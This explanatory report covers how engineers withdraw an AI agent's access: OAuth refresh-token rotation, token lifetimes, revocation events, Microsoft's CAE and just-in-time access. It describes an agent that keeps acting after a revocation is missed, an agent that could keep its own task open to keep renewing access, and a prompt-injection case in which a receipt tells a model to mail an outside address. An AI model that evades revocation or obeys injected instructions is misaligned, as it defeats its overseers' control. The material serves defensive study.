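An issuer's success response to a revocation request is weak evidence that access has stopped. The standard has the issuer return the same success code for a token that was already invalid, so an engineer who pastes in the wrong string will see no error. API Evangelist (2026) adds that the code confirms only that the issuer processed the request.

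The engineer can't rely on the standard revocation request to stop a misbehaving agent, because the request has to come from the client that received the token, which here is the agent's own software. The engineer therefore needs a separate control at the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for resource owners to revoke grants in other ways, but leave the design of such controls to each issuer.

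### An hour for one token, no fixed limit for the other

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) advises issuers to make bearer tokens last an hour or less, particularly for clients in web browsers and other places where tokens may leak. A leaked token then does less damage. The paper gives no calculation to support the one-hour limit, but the federal guidance of September 2026 sets the same limit.

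Hardt sets no comparable limit for refresh tokens, which he describes as typically long-lasting. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, updated its security advice. Its *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* recommends that a refresh token expire if the client has not used it for some time, and lets the issuer choose how long. This removes authority from an agent that has stopped working, but not from one that keeps using its refresh token after its task is finished.

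### How rotation catches a thief

A refresh token is more valuable to a thief than an access token, because it represents the full scope of the grant and can be used to obtain new access tokens. If the client can keep a secret, the issuer requires that secret at every refresh, so a thief can't use the refresh token alone. Many programs, such as those people install on their own computers, can't keep a secret. OAuth calls them public clients. The IETF requires issuers either to bind a public client's refresh token to a key held by the client or to use rotation, which Hardt had already suggested in 2012.

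With rotation, each refresh token works once. The issuer answers every refresh with a new access token and a new refresh token, retires the old refresh token, and remembers which grant it belonged to. Suppose a thief finds the agent's token in a log:

1. At 14:00 the agent's software receives A1 and R1.
2. At 14:20 the thief copies R1.
3. At 14:30 the thief sends R1 to the issuer and receives A2 and R2. The issuer retires R1.
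4. At 15:00 A1 expires, and the agent's software sends R1. The issuer has a record of retiring R1, so the second use reveals that something is wrong.
5. The issuer cannot tell which of the two is the thief. It cancels R2, and the engineer has to authorise the agent again.
6. At 15:30 A2 expires, and the thief's authority ends.

The thief has had access for an hour. If the thief had refreshed again just before 15:00, it could have been almost an hour and a half. If the agent's software had refreshed before the thief did, the issuer would have refused the thief's first attempt.

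Now suppose that the agent finishes its work and exits at 14:50, so nobody sends R1 a second time. The thief exchanges R2 for R3 an hour later, then R3 for R4, and looks like an ordinary client in the issuer's records. Because the thief refreshes on schedule, the inactivity limit never applies. Any agent that finishes within the life of its first access token leaves behind an unused refresh token. The agent's software can revoke that token before exiting, or the issuer can decline to provide refresh tokens for short jobs.

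Rotation also fails to detect an agent that misuses its own token, because only one party is using it. It can also produce false alarms. If two agents share R1 and both send it at 15:00, the issuer has the same evidence as in the theft and cuts both off. Agents that work in parallel therefore need separate grants. Separate grants also let the engineer revoke one agent's access while the others keep running.

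Binding the refresh token to a key avoids having to decide which user is genuine, but gives no protection once a thief has both the token and the key. A thief who has taken over the agent's computer may still be able to use a key stored in a protected hardware module, but only while they can reach the module.

Software may also leave the IETF's protections switched off. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* lists a separate setting for each recommendation relevant to the library, and the default preserves the older behaviour.

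### Standing access in instalments

When a client uses a refresh token, Hardt requires the issuer to authenticate the client where possible and to confirm that the token is valid and belongs to that client. None of these checks establishes whether anyone still wants the agent to have its authority. The main objection to OAuth's combination is that a refresh token used this way gives the agent standing access, renewed an hour at a time. The renewals are also easy to overlook because, as *Access Token Lifetime* notes, services often build them into the software they give developers.

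The exposure gap is at most D + L, where D is the time from when authority should have ended until somebody decides to revoke it, and L is the time from that decision until the revocation takes effect. With self-contained access tokens, L is at most the issuer's own delay plus one token lifetime T, ignoring clock errors. The objection is that shortening T reduces L but not D. If an unused grant goes unnoticed for three months, it makes almost no difference whether its access tokens last an hour or five minutes.

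The theft from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent, gives an idea of how large D can be. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence team, dates the thefts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Larsen told CyberScoop that the attackers had automated the work with a program, and he described more than 700 organisations as potentially affected.

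In a later CyberScoop report, Salesloft said the attackers had been in its systems for months, through June, before they entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens. One of Google's analysts said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

Larsen and colleagues do not say how long the stolen access tokens lasted or how often the attackers renewed them. If each token lasted an hour, one would have covered less than half a percent of the twelve days (288 hours). If the tokens could not be renewed, the attackers would have had to go back for new ones every hour, which they might have managed for as long as they could get into the place where Drift stored them.

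Google said the attacks stopped when the two companies revoked access, and hundreds of customers did not each have to find and remove the connection first. However, the revocation on 20 August covered only Salesforce. On 9 August the attackers had also used tokens from Drift Email, a separate integration, to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 26 August, Google's advisory still included Salesloft's assessment that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google confirmed the Workspace intrusion and revoked the Drift Email tokens on 28 August, 19 days after it happened.

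Rotation might have exposed the theft sooner if the attackers were using refresh tokens, since Drift was still running and would have sent tokens that the attackers had already used. But the IETF requires rotation or binding only for public clients, and Drift ran on its vendor's servers, where a client can normally keep a secret. Attackers who can read a vendor's stored tokens may also find the secrets and keys stored with them. Salesloft later replaced its customers' OAuth tokens, shortened sessions on its internal systems and improved its logging. The logging is probably the most useful of these changes against a repeat attack, because it is aimed at D.

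The Drift case supports the objection for authority that nobody is watching. The refresh token let people end the theft quickly once they had found it, but didn't help them find it. An issuer could get more out of the arrangement by reconsidering at each refresh whether to keep granting access.

### Jobs that outlast every access token

Long jobs are hardly practical without refresh tokens. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described porting it to the Rust programming language in 11 days with about 50 agent workflows. An agent that worked for all 264 hours would need 264 successive hour-long access tokens, although individual workflows may have been far shorter than the project. Without refresh tokens, someone would have to log in every hour, day and night. The practical choice is between an access token that lasts for days and unattended renewal,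 which at least lets the issuer refuse at any of the 263 renewals.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth. Its November 2025 specification recommends short-lived access tokens, without giving a specific lifetime, and requires issuers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients. An issuer can follow both rules and still renew an agent's authority for eleven days without checking whether anyone needs the work.

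To find out, the issuer would need information from outside OAuth. In the web shop, it could check whether the engineer still works for the company and may still deploy, whether the repair is still open in the company's issue tracker, and how many deployments remain under a limit set at the start. It could also ask the engineer to approve every renewal, but hourly requests would soon cause the consent fatigue that NIST warns about.

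The engineer's own status is the easiest to check, because the identity service already stores it. The IETF also permits issuers to revoke refresh tokens when a user changes their password or logs out. For an agent that is supposed to work overnight, it is better to revoke the token when the engineer loses the right to deploy than when they log out, since logging out would end the agent's authority when the engineer goes home.

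Checking the issue tracker catches finished tasks, which otherwise tend to go unreported. If someone closes the repair at 14:20, the issuer refuses the refresh at 15:00, and nobody has to remember that the agent had a token. But an agent that can edit the tracker could leave its own task open, or reopen it, and keep renewing its access token.

A budget also limits an agent that misbehaves while its task is still open. The deployment service has to report each deployment to the issuer, which brings back some of the traffic that self-contained tokens avoid, although the issuer only needs the total at each renewal. Between renewals, the agent can exceed its budget unless the deployment service keeps its own count. For example, an agent with one deployment left at 14:00 and a token that lasts until 15:00 could make fifty deployments in that hour.

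The issuer can also renew only part of the authority, because Hardt allows it to issue an access token with fewer rights than the client requested. If the engineer has not looked at the work since the previous day, the next token could let the agent read logs and run tests but not deploy. The refresh token must keep its original scope even when the issuer rotates it, so once the engineer is back, a refresh can restore the right to deploy without a new grant.

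## The case for revoking on demand

An issuer can reconsider an agent's authority at each refresh, but its decision has no effect until the agent requests a new token. Supporters of revocation on demand argue that shorter lifetimes can't solve this for a fast agent. At four calls a second, the rate in Deochake's test, an agent can make 1,200 calls with a five-minute token. A ten-second token still allows 40, and the agent would need 360 tokens an hour to keep working.

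Supporters of revoking on demand prefer to send each revocation to every enforcement point as soon as the engineer makes it. The revocation then stops the agent and anyone else with a copy of its token, including a thief. If it arrives within seconds, the expiry time should hardly matter, and the issuer can hand out tokens that last a day. Agents would then renew less often and could keep working while the issuer is down.

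Microsoft reached this position after experimenting with shorter token lifetimes. Its identity service, Entra ID, issues tokens for products such as Outlook and Teams, and customers complained about the delay between a change in a user's status and its enforcement. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company found shorter lifetimes "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

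### Asking the issuer about each request

The most direct method is for the enforcement point to ask the issuer whether a token is still good. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines a standard form for this exchange. With the web shop's deployment token, it would work as follows:

1. At 14:06 the agent sends a deployment request with its token.
2. The deployment service forwards the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection, together with a credential of its own. Without this second credential, an attacker could submit guesses until the issuer confirmed one.
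3. The issuer makes the usual checks on the token and also looks up whether anybody has revoked it.
4. The issuer replies that the token is active. It can add the scope, the client's name and the times of issue and expiry.
5. The service compares the scope with the request and deploys.
6. At 14:07 the engineer revokes the grant. When the agent tries again at 14:08, the issuer replies only that the token is inactive, and the service refuses the request.

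The method also works for self-contained tokens, so a company can keep its signed tokens and add the query only where it needs fast revocation.

Entra ID doesn't offer introspection. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), Microsoft considers an extra round trip for every call too much overhead at its scale. The number of round trips falls sharply if the enforcement point can reuse an answer for a short time, which Richer allows. If the deployment service keeps each answer for ten seconds and the agent makes four calls a second, one query serves about 41 calls by Gray and Cheriton's formula.

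In exchange, the service can keep accepting a revoked token for up to ten seconds. If the service queried the issuer at 14:06:55 and the engineer revokes the grant at 14:07:00, the token works until 14:07:05. The stored answer is in effect a lease on the issuer's decision, and its term limits the revocation delay even if the token lasts a day. A company can set a different term for each service, such as a minute for reading logs and no reuse for releases to production. Richer suggests switching off reuse in highly sensitive environments.

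### Sending revocations to subscribers

Most of those queries return the same answer as the previous one. The issuer can avoid them by sending a message only when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such messages between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for changes that affect a session in progress.

The sending system is the transmitter and the other is the receiver. As slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, explain, the receiver gives the transmitter a web address for events. The rest of the process in the web shop would be:

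1. At 14:07 the engineer revokes the agent's grant.
2. The issuer, acting as transmitter, writes a session-revoked event, which identifies the issuer, the intended recipient and the session that has ended.
3. The issuer signs the event and sends it to the receiver's address.
4. The receiver checks the signature, stores the event and acknowledges it.
5. The receiver passes the news to the enforcement points it serves, and they refuse the agent's token from then on.

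A receiver can also collect events by polling the transmitter at intervals. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) lets an event identify a single session or a combination such as a user and a device, in which case it covers every matching session. An issuer can therefore end the agent's session without ending the engineer's. The profile covers "human or robotic users". An event can also include the time of the revocation separately from the time of the message. The two are 168 seconds apart in one sample message, and although those values are only illustrative, a receiver could use real ones to measure the delay.

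The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced in September 2025 that both specifications were final. A further profile, meant to make different vendors' products work together, is still a draft. Its working group decided on 15 September 2026 to revise it and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

Somebody also has to tell the issuer to revoke, and only the client can send OAuth's standard revocation request. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security tool or an employer's login service could send, asking the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. The issuer would have to cancel the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new tokens. It should also cancel the access tokens, but it may report success without doing so, because cancelling self-contained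 tokens may not be feasible.

The success code therefore means only that revocation has begun. An issuer may send the requester a CAEP event when it has finished, but is not required to. If an agent shares the engineer's login, using the request to stop the agent would also affect the engineer. Parecki warns that an attacker could use the request to lock people out. The proposal was an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and Parecki's latest version expired in late August 2026.

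### Refusing everything issued before a cut-off

An engineer may not know how many tokens an agent has obtained or where the copies are. A cut-off time can block all of them at once, because a signed token usually contains its issue time and the enforcement point can refuse any token from before the cut-off. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, lets an administrator end a role's active sessions this way, with a rule that denies requests made with credentials issued before a chosen time.

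Suppose the agent obtained one deployment token at 13:30 and another at 13:50.

1. At 14:07 the engineer adds a rule that the deployment service must refuse this agent's tokens if they date from before 14:07.
2. At 14:08 the agent presents the token from 13:30. Its signature is valid and it has not expired, but it is older than the cut-off, so the service refuses it.
3. The agent tries the token from 13:50, and the service refuses that as well.
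4. At 14:09 the agent requests a new token. If the issuer provides one, it is dated 14:09 and the service accepts it.

To stop a misbehaving agent, the engineer must revoke its current access token and also revoke its refresh token or otherwise block new access tokens. After a theft, it can be useful to let the rightful agent get a new token. The agent can then carry on, while the thief's copies of the old token no longer work. This locks the thief out only if the thief can't get new tokens too.

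The rule resembles Rivest's demand for recent evidence, but it sets a fixed cut-off time instead of a maximum age. It needs little storage because the service keeps one time per agent, however many tokens exist. The service can delete the rule once the last of the old tokens has expired, which is by 15:07 if tokens last an hour. The rule relies on the issuer's clock. If that clock is two minutes fast, a token issued at 14:06 is stamped 14:08 and is still accepted. The rule also has to reach every enforcement point, which is easiest if one company runs them all.

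### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which builds on CAEP, is the clearest large-scale example of replacing short token lifetimes with fast revocation. Entra ID sends events to services such as Exchange Online (email) and SharePoint Online (file storage) when a user's account is deleted or disabled, the user's password changes, multifactor authentication is turned on, an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, or Microsoft's monitoring finds that the user is at high risk.

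When a program presents a token after such an event, the service refuses it even though it has not expired. The refusal includes a claims challenge, an instruction to discard the stored token and return to Entra ID. Entra ID then rechecks the user's access and may prompt the user to log in again. This works well when the user is at a computer, but an agent running overnight would have to wait until morning for someone to log in.

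An Entra ID access token lasts about an hour by default, but a program that can handle claims challenges may get one that lasts up to 28 hours. Microsoft warns that revocation can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, although services enforce network location restrictions instantly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) quotes Microsoft's claim that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture", but expresses doubt that longer lifetimes are always good.

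The claim depends on how often revocation fails. An ordinary token leaves a gap of at most 60 minutes. A long one leaves a gap of at most 15 minutes if the event arrives, and of up to 1,680 minutes (28 hours) if it doesn't. Suppose that a proportion p of revocations fail. Taking the longest gap in each case, the long token does better on average only if

15(1 − p) + 1,680p < 60

which requires p to be below about 2.7%. Even if every successful event arrived instantly, p would have to be below 60/1,680, or 3.6%. A company that misses one revocation in twenty would do better on this measure with hour-long tokens and no events at all.

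Microsoft's documentation gives no failure rate, but p has to include every case in which nobody asks for a revocation. Finishing a task doesn't by itself trigger any of the listed events. Unless the agent's software gives up the token, a half-hour job can leave its authority in place for more than a day afterward. The trade therefore suits an employee who works all week much better than an agent whose tasks are short.

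The security company ERNW tested CAE and published the results on its blog, Insinuator. The researchers triggered each kind of event three times for four services and retried their token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Refusals triggered by high user risk usually took two to five minutes, because Microsoft first has to calculate the risk. Three runs per case is a small sample, but the typical delays were well below the documented 15 minutes.

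Coverage was much less impressive, as only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the researchers could inspect supported CAE. Services without support continue to issue short tokens, and only seven of the 33 issued long ones, so low coverage is a weaker objection to long tokens than it may seem. Still, a company can't rely on CAE alone. Azure Resource Manager, which programs use to set up and change systems in Microsoft's cloud, showed no sign of support, and outside companies have no public way to add CAE to their own services.

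The client also chooses whether to request a CAE token. According to Insinuator, a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, which CAE events do not affect. That token lasts up to 90 minutes, which is shorter than the lifetime of a CAE token.

Some ways of withdrawing authority don't trigger immediate revocation. If an administrator only removes a user from the group that may deploy, the change can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint, according to Microsoft. For immediate effect, the administrator must also revoke the user's session.

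Support for programs that have their own identity, the closest match to a well-configured agent, is narrower still. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to the data in Microsoft's office products, so an agent that deploys a web shop through Azure Resource Manager gets no benefit. Even for Graph requests, it recognises only three events: disabling the identity, deleting it, and detecting high risk.

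Companies can get fast revocation without long-lived tokens. ERNW confirmed that setting any limit on how often users must sign in returns CAE tokens to the standard lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. A revocation event then ends access within minutes, and if the event is missed, the token still expires within 90 minutes. Tokens must be refreshed more often, however, which Microsoft argues makes services less resilient.

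### Six stages of a revocation

A missed revocation is not always visible to the person who requested it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, examine agents that reach their tools through several gateways, each of which stores its own copy of the agent's authority. The gateways are the enforcement points. They divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
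- **C1:** The transmitter puts a signed event in a durable queue, so that a restart will not lose it.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the event, or the receiver collects it by polling and acknowledges it.
- **C3:** The receiver verifies the event and stores it durably.
- **C4:** Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the agent, and has issued a receipt that says so.
- **C5:** No forbidden action takes effect through any of the gateways during a stated period afterwards.

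An action's effect is a lasting change, such as a new file or a new row in a database. Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete if C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway that might accept the grant. The middle stages show progress but don't count towards completion. The verdict covers only a fixed list of gateways, a fixed set of calls and a fixed period.

They prove that nobody can establish from C0 to C3 alone that a revocation is complete. The proof compares two cases in which the issuer, transmitter and receiver produce exactly the same records. In the first case, the receiver then informs every gateway and all the agent's calls fail. In the second, the connection from the receiver to one gateway is broken, so that gateway keeps the old authority and accepts a call that creates a file.

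A monitoring program that has only the records up to C3 must report the same result in both cases. Reporting "complete" would be wrong in the second case, but if it reports "not complete", it can never confirm completion in the first. It needs evidence from the gateways and their effects, or a stronger assumption about the system, such as a guarantee that messages arrive within a certain time or that a gateway refuses requests when it loses contact.

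The proof is simple and its premise may look obvious, but the status messages engineers receive often come from the early stages of revocation. Parecki's success code, for example, guarantees only that the issuer has started revoking. Even his optional completion notice concerns the issuer's own tokens and doesn't require confirmation from any gateway.

### An experiment with a broken connection

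Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines in one AWS region to show the problem in a running system. Eight were gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, and two programs, one to issue the calls and one to control the fault. Receiver A passed events to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

They repeated the following procedure 30 times, changing the order of the first two phases from one block to the next:

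1. In the normal phase, they started a session in Keycloak and logged out, which made Keycloak send a signed session-revoked event to both receivers. They waited for the gateways to apply it and then sent 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one database row if it got through.
2. In the fault phase, they did the same with a new session, but blocked the connection from receiver B to the gateways. Everything else continued to work, including the connection from Keycloak to receiver B and the agents' route to the gateways.
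3. In the recovery phase, they removed the block, waited for the missing receipts, and sent the calls again.

They counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports. In the normal and recovery phases, none of the calls had any effect. In the fault phase of each of the 30 blocks, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) succeeded, even though receiver B had acknowledged and stored the event each time. Over the whole run, these calls created 3,360 files and rows after the revocation. A second set of 16 machines produced identical totals.

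The 49.78% is a result of the chosen layout. Receiver B's four gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, and all 112 got through. If receiver B had served one gateway out of eight, the figure would have been about an eighth. The experiment doesn't measure how often such connections break in practice, and repeating it 60 times doesn't change that. The researchers also wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, and Keycloak's support for Shared Signals was experimental.

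It does show that half the system can stay open while every record up to the receiver looks normal. Keycloak correctly marked the event as delivered, which made repair harder. In a related test, polling could deliver revocations as well as pushing could, but it would not recover an event that a receiver had already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer treated that event as pending.

The researchers then tested a live agent that could respond to what happened. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to attempt ten file and database tasks from a public benchmark. The researchers revoked its session after its first tool call but before it received the result. They did 20 runs with normal delivery and 20 with the fault.

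| | Normal delivery | Broken connection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The 145 effects were 66 changes to files and 79 to databases, spread over 16 runs. Revocation affects the number of calls, because an agent whose calls are refused may give up, while one whose calls succeed carries on with its task. The counts therefore don't show that the fault made the agent eleven times as active. Only 4 of the study's 60 runs, which included 20 with no revocation, completed their task, so the test is better evidence about the damage a failing agent can do after a missed revocation than about ordinary productive work.

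### Receipts, silence and a backstop

Defenders of revocation can accept these results but argue that the tested system was incomplete. The issuer could keep an event pending until every gateway has returned a receipt. In the experiment, four receipts would still have been missing after a few seconds, so the engineer would have known which gateways to disconnect. Liu and colleagues suggest that important workflows could also pause new calls until the receipts arrive, check each call with the issuer immediately, or stop the affected parts of the task.

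The records are manageable. On a single machine, their monitoring program took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways, though they say a production system would need to store receipts in batches. Keeping a complete list of enforcement points is harder. If somebody adds a gateway and forgets to register it, nobody will notice that its receipt is missing.

Receipts help people discover a failure, but someone still has to act on it unless the gateway refuses requests when it stops receiving messages. The OpenID Foundation's draft interoperability profile (2026) requires transmitters to support verification events, which are test messages that let a receiver check that a quiet connection still works. These would not have caught the fault in the experiment, because the connection from Keycloak to receiver B worked throughout, and the test message has to travel all the way to the gateway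 to detect such a fault.

Suppose the issuer signs a message every ten seconds, and each gateway refuses all requests if its latest message is more than 30 seconds old. Gateways 5 to 8 would then have started refusing requests within about half a minute of losing contact. Each message should also contain the number of the latest revocation, so that a gateway can tell if the receiver has passed on the routine messages but lost a revocation. This is close to Deochake's heartbeat, except that the issuer sends the signal to the gateway, so a broken connection stops every agent behind that gateway.

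If the receipts and the silence rule both fail, the token's expiry still ends the agent's authority, even at a gateway that never receives the revocation. The web shop's hour-long token stops working at 14:30. A 28-hour token issued at the same time would work until 17:30 the next day, more than 27 hours after the engineer tried to stop the agent. Fast revocation can justify a longer lifetime, but no longer than the company is willing to wait if a revocation doesn't arrive. A day may be acceptable for an agent that reads public documentation, but even an hour is a long time for one that can replace the program customers are using.

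## Just-in-time privileged access: no authority until it is requested

Just-in-time access aims to leave a holder with no privileged authority by default. The holder gains authority only when it requests some, and loses it again after a set time. If the agent had held no right to deploy at 14:07, the engineer would have had nothing to revoke, and a broken connection to a gateway would not have mattered.

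Security teams developed just-in-time access for human administrators, whose accounts can delete a database or lock a company out of its own systems. Many administrators have standing access, so someone who needs it for five hours a week also has it for the other 163, as does anyone who steals the account. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) argues that least privilege, or giving people only the access their work requires, depends on eliminating standing privileges. Nancy Wang, 1Password's technology chief, goes further in Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*, saying that "a credential that persists is already compromised". She was announcing a product for coding agents, and her claim is exaggerated, but a thief can't copy a credential that hasn't been issued.

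### Eligible, active, expired

In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Entra ID, a person can have an active or an eligible assignment to a role, which is a named set of permissions. Someone with an active assignment can use the role at once, while someone with an eligible assignment must activate it first, which may involve a second login check, a written reason or somebody's approval. Microsoft notes that the role gives the same access in both cases.

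Suppose the web shop's engineer is eligible to deploy to production:

1. In January an administrator makes the engineer eligible for the deployment role, for at most an hour at a time.
2. At 13:25 on the day of the repair, the engineer requests the role for 30 minutes and gives the bug report as the reason.
3. A colleague receives an email, reads the request and approves it at 13:30.
4. The system gives the engineer's account the role until 14:00. It logs the request, the reason and the colleague's name.
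5. The engineer deploys the repair at 13:40.
6. At 14:00 the system removes the role.

At 14:07 the engineer's account can't deploy anything, so a thief who has just copied the session can't either. The engineer can request the role again, because eligibility for it lasts until a separate end date, if one is set.

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a similar product. An administrator writes an entitlement, which sets who may request a role, the longest time they may have it, and whether they need a reason or an approval. Sensitive roles can require two levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each. A request expires if nobody answers it within 24 hours. The engineer could also have ended the grant at 13:41, once the deployment had succeeded, and Google Cloud suggests that organisations recommend that staff end grants when they no longer need them.

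Privileged Access Manager also accepts agents as requesters, so the company could let the coding agent request the deployment role instead of giving it a deployment token at the start of the job. A requester can schedule a grant up to seven days ahead, so the engineer doesn't have to stay awake to answer requests for overnight work. At 17:00, a colleague could approve a grant that starts at 02:00.

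The product adds a temporary entry, with a time condition, to the access policy of whatever the role covers. How quickly a grant is activated or revoked depends on how quickly Google's systems pass on policy changes, so ending a grant early involves a delay, like any ordinary revocation.

### Thin evidence on incidents

Microsoft's and Google Cloud's documentation gives no figure for incidents avoided through just-in-time access, and much of the public case for it rests on examples. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) cites the breach of the software company Retool, where attackers used one administrator's overprivileged account to manipulate customer data. This example shows that broad access made the breach worse, but just-in-time access would have prevented it only if the attackers could not also have activated the role.

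The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate from Google. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a programme that requires every change to a production system to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited emergency procedure. Google's engineers reviewed a sample of reports on past outages, judged which outages the programme would have prevented or made less severe, and extrapolated to about 13% of the outages in scope. They did not compare outages before and after the programme, and the estimate covers its rate limits and safety checks as well as the removal of direct access.

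Their slides also contain a calculation that explains the worry about standing access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one. With 100 such teams, or 1,400 engineers, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1400, about 75%. Just-in-time access reduces how long each engineer can deploy, but not how many engineers may do so. This helps a great deal against theft and less against mistakes, since people mostly make mistakes while they are using their access. It would stop someone from shutting down the live shop by typing in the wrong window if their active role covered only the test system.

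*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation of 12 scripted agent workflows, each four to seven steps long. At each step, it counted every permission that the agent could use but did not need. An agent with full standing access averaged 117.3 of these unneeded "capability-steps" per workflow, compared with 13 for an agent that received each permission when it first needed it and then kept it. Most of the difference came from permissions that the workflow never required.

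The remaining 13 were permissions that the agent had finished using, and the agent with full access also had 13 of these. Yu and colleagues then ran a mail workflow with Qwen2 7B, a small language model, and hid an instruction in a delivery receipt telling it to send a second message to an outside address. The on-demand agent did so in all three runs, because it still had the right to send mail from its first message. When the system withdrew each permission after its step, the model tried just as often but never succeeded. The researchers wrote the workflows and told the system exactly what each step required, so the results illustrate how the mechanism works but don't predict its effect in a company. They do show that just-in-time access requires removing authority automatically as well as granting it late.

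### An eligible thief

In PIM, if a role does not require approval, an eligible person can use it as soon as they activate it. Critics can fairly call this standing access with an extra click. TrustedSec, which tests the security of Entra ID installations, tells customers to count eligible accounts when listing who holds the most powerful roles. It also finds that most of the organisations it assesses still rely mainly on permanent membership, even when they use PIM.

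The extra step adds protection if it requires evidence that a thief lacks. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* shows that this depends on when PIM requires the check and what the check covers. PIM may skip the second login check if the user has already passed one in the same session, so a thief with a stolen session may not face it. An administrator can require a fresh login for every activation, although one login then covers any further activations in the next ten minutes. Once the role is active, the user can exercise it from a different device than the one that passed the check.

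Even an automatic activation is logged and expires. If an engineer's account activates the deployment role at 03:12 on a Sunday, that log entry is easier to notice than another deployment by an account that can always deploy.

An agent can't confirm a login on a phone. If it may activate the role by itself, its eligibility works much like a refresh token, and the engineer has to remove that eligibility as well as end the current grant. Automatic activation still helps once a task is finished, because an agent that has stopped working stops requesting access. It provides almost no protection against a misbehaving agent unless something checks each request and can refuse it.

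### Accounts kept in a safe

A company that removes all standing access can lock itself out. Suppose every top-level administrator in Entra ID is only eligible for the role and needs approval to activate it, but nobody has named any approvers. The default approvers are the active top-level administrators, and there are none, so nobody can approve the requests. A phone network failure can also lock administrators out if they need their phones to activate a role.

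Microsoft advises organisations to keep at least two emergency accounts with the highest role permanently active, which is the kind of access that just-in-time systems are supposed to abolish. The credentials for these accounts must not expire, and the organisation must exempt the accounts from rules that could block a login.

The defence of keeping emergency accounts is that two closely watched accounts are much safer than fifty ordinary ones. Microsoft recommends storing the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations, alerting other administrators at every login, reviewing each use afterwards, and testing the accounts at least every 90 days. Nobody uses these accounts for daily work, so any unplanned login is a reason to investigate. An agent that searches configuration files for credentials also can't reach a hardware key in a safe. Google's book on secure and reliable systems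 describes a stricter approach, in which Google restricts one of its emergency mechanisms to "panic rooms" with additional physical access controls.

The defence fails if emergency access becomes routine. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, a guide to the company's use of Google's product, requires a peer or manager to sign off during business hours but grants full access without approval during on-call hours. That is understandable when a shop is down at three in the morning, but an agent should not inherit the rule, since it would then be checked least when the fewest people are watching. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

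### What a 97% approval rate means

Approvals depend on the approver's judgement. Google's book warns that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, and recommends that someone else audit some of the approvals. It also says that approvers can be more confident when granting a narrow action than a broad role.

An engineer might request a privileged role twice a week, but an agent may ask permission hundreds of times a day, which makes volume a problem for reviewers. If a reviewer takes 15 seconds to read each request, reading 200 of them takes 50 minutes.

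The best-known evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Approving a prompt is not quite a just-in-time grant, because the command usually runs with authority that the agent's process already has, but the user makes the same kind of decision.

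A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users click without reading, though people often cite it as proof. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a careful user might refuse all 10, along with 20 harmless ones because they would rather do the work differently, while a careless user might refuse one dangerous prompt and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97%. The measure that matters is the share of dangerous requests a person refuses, and measuring it requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

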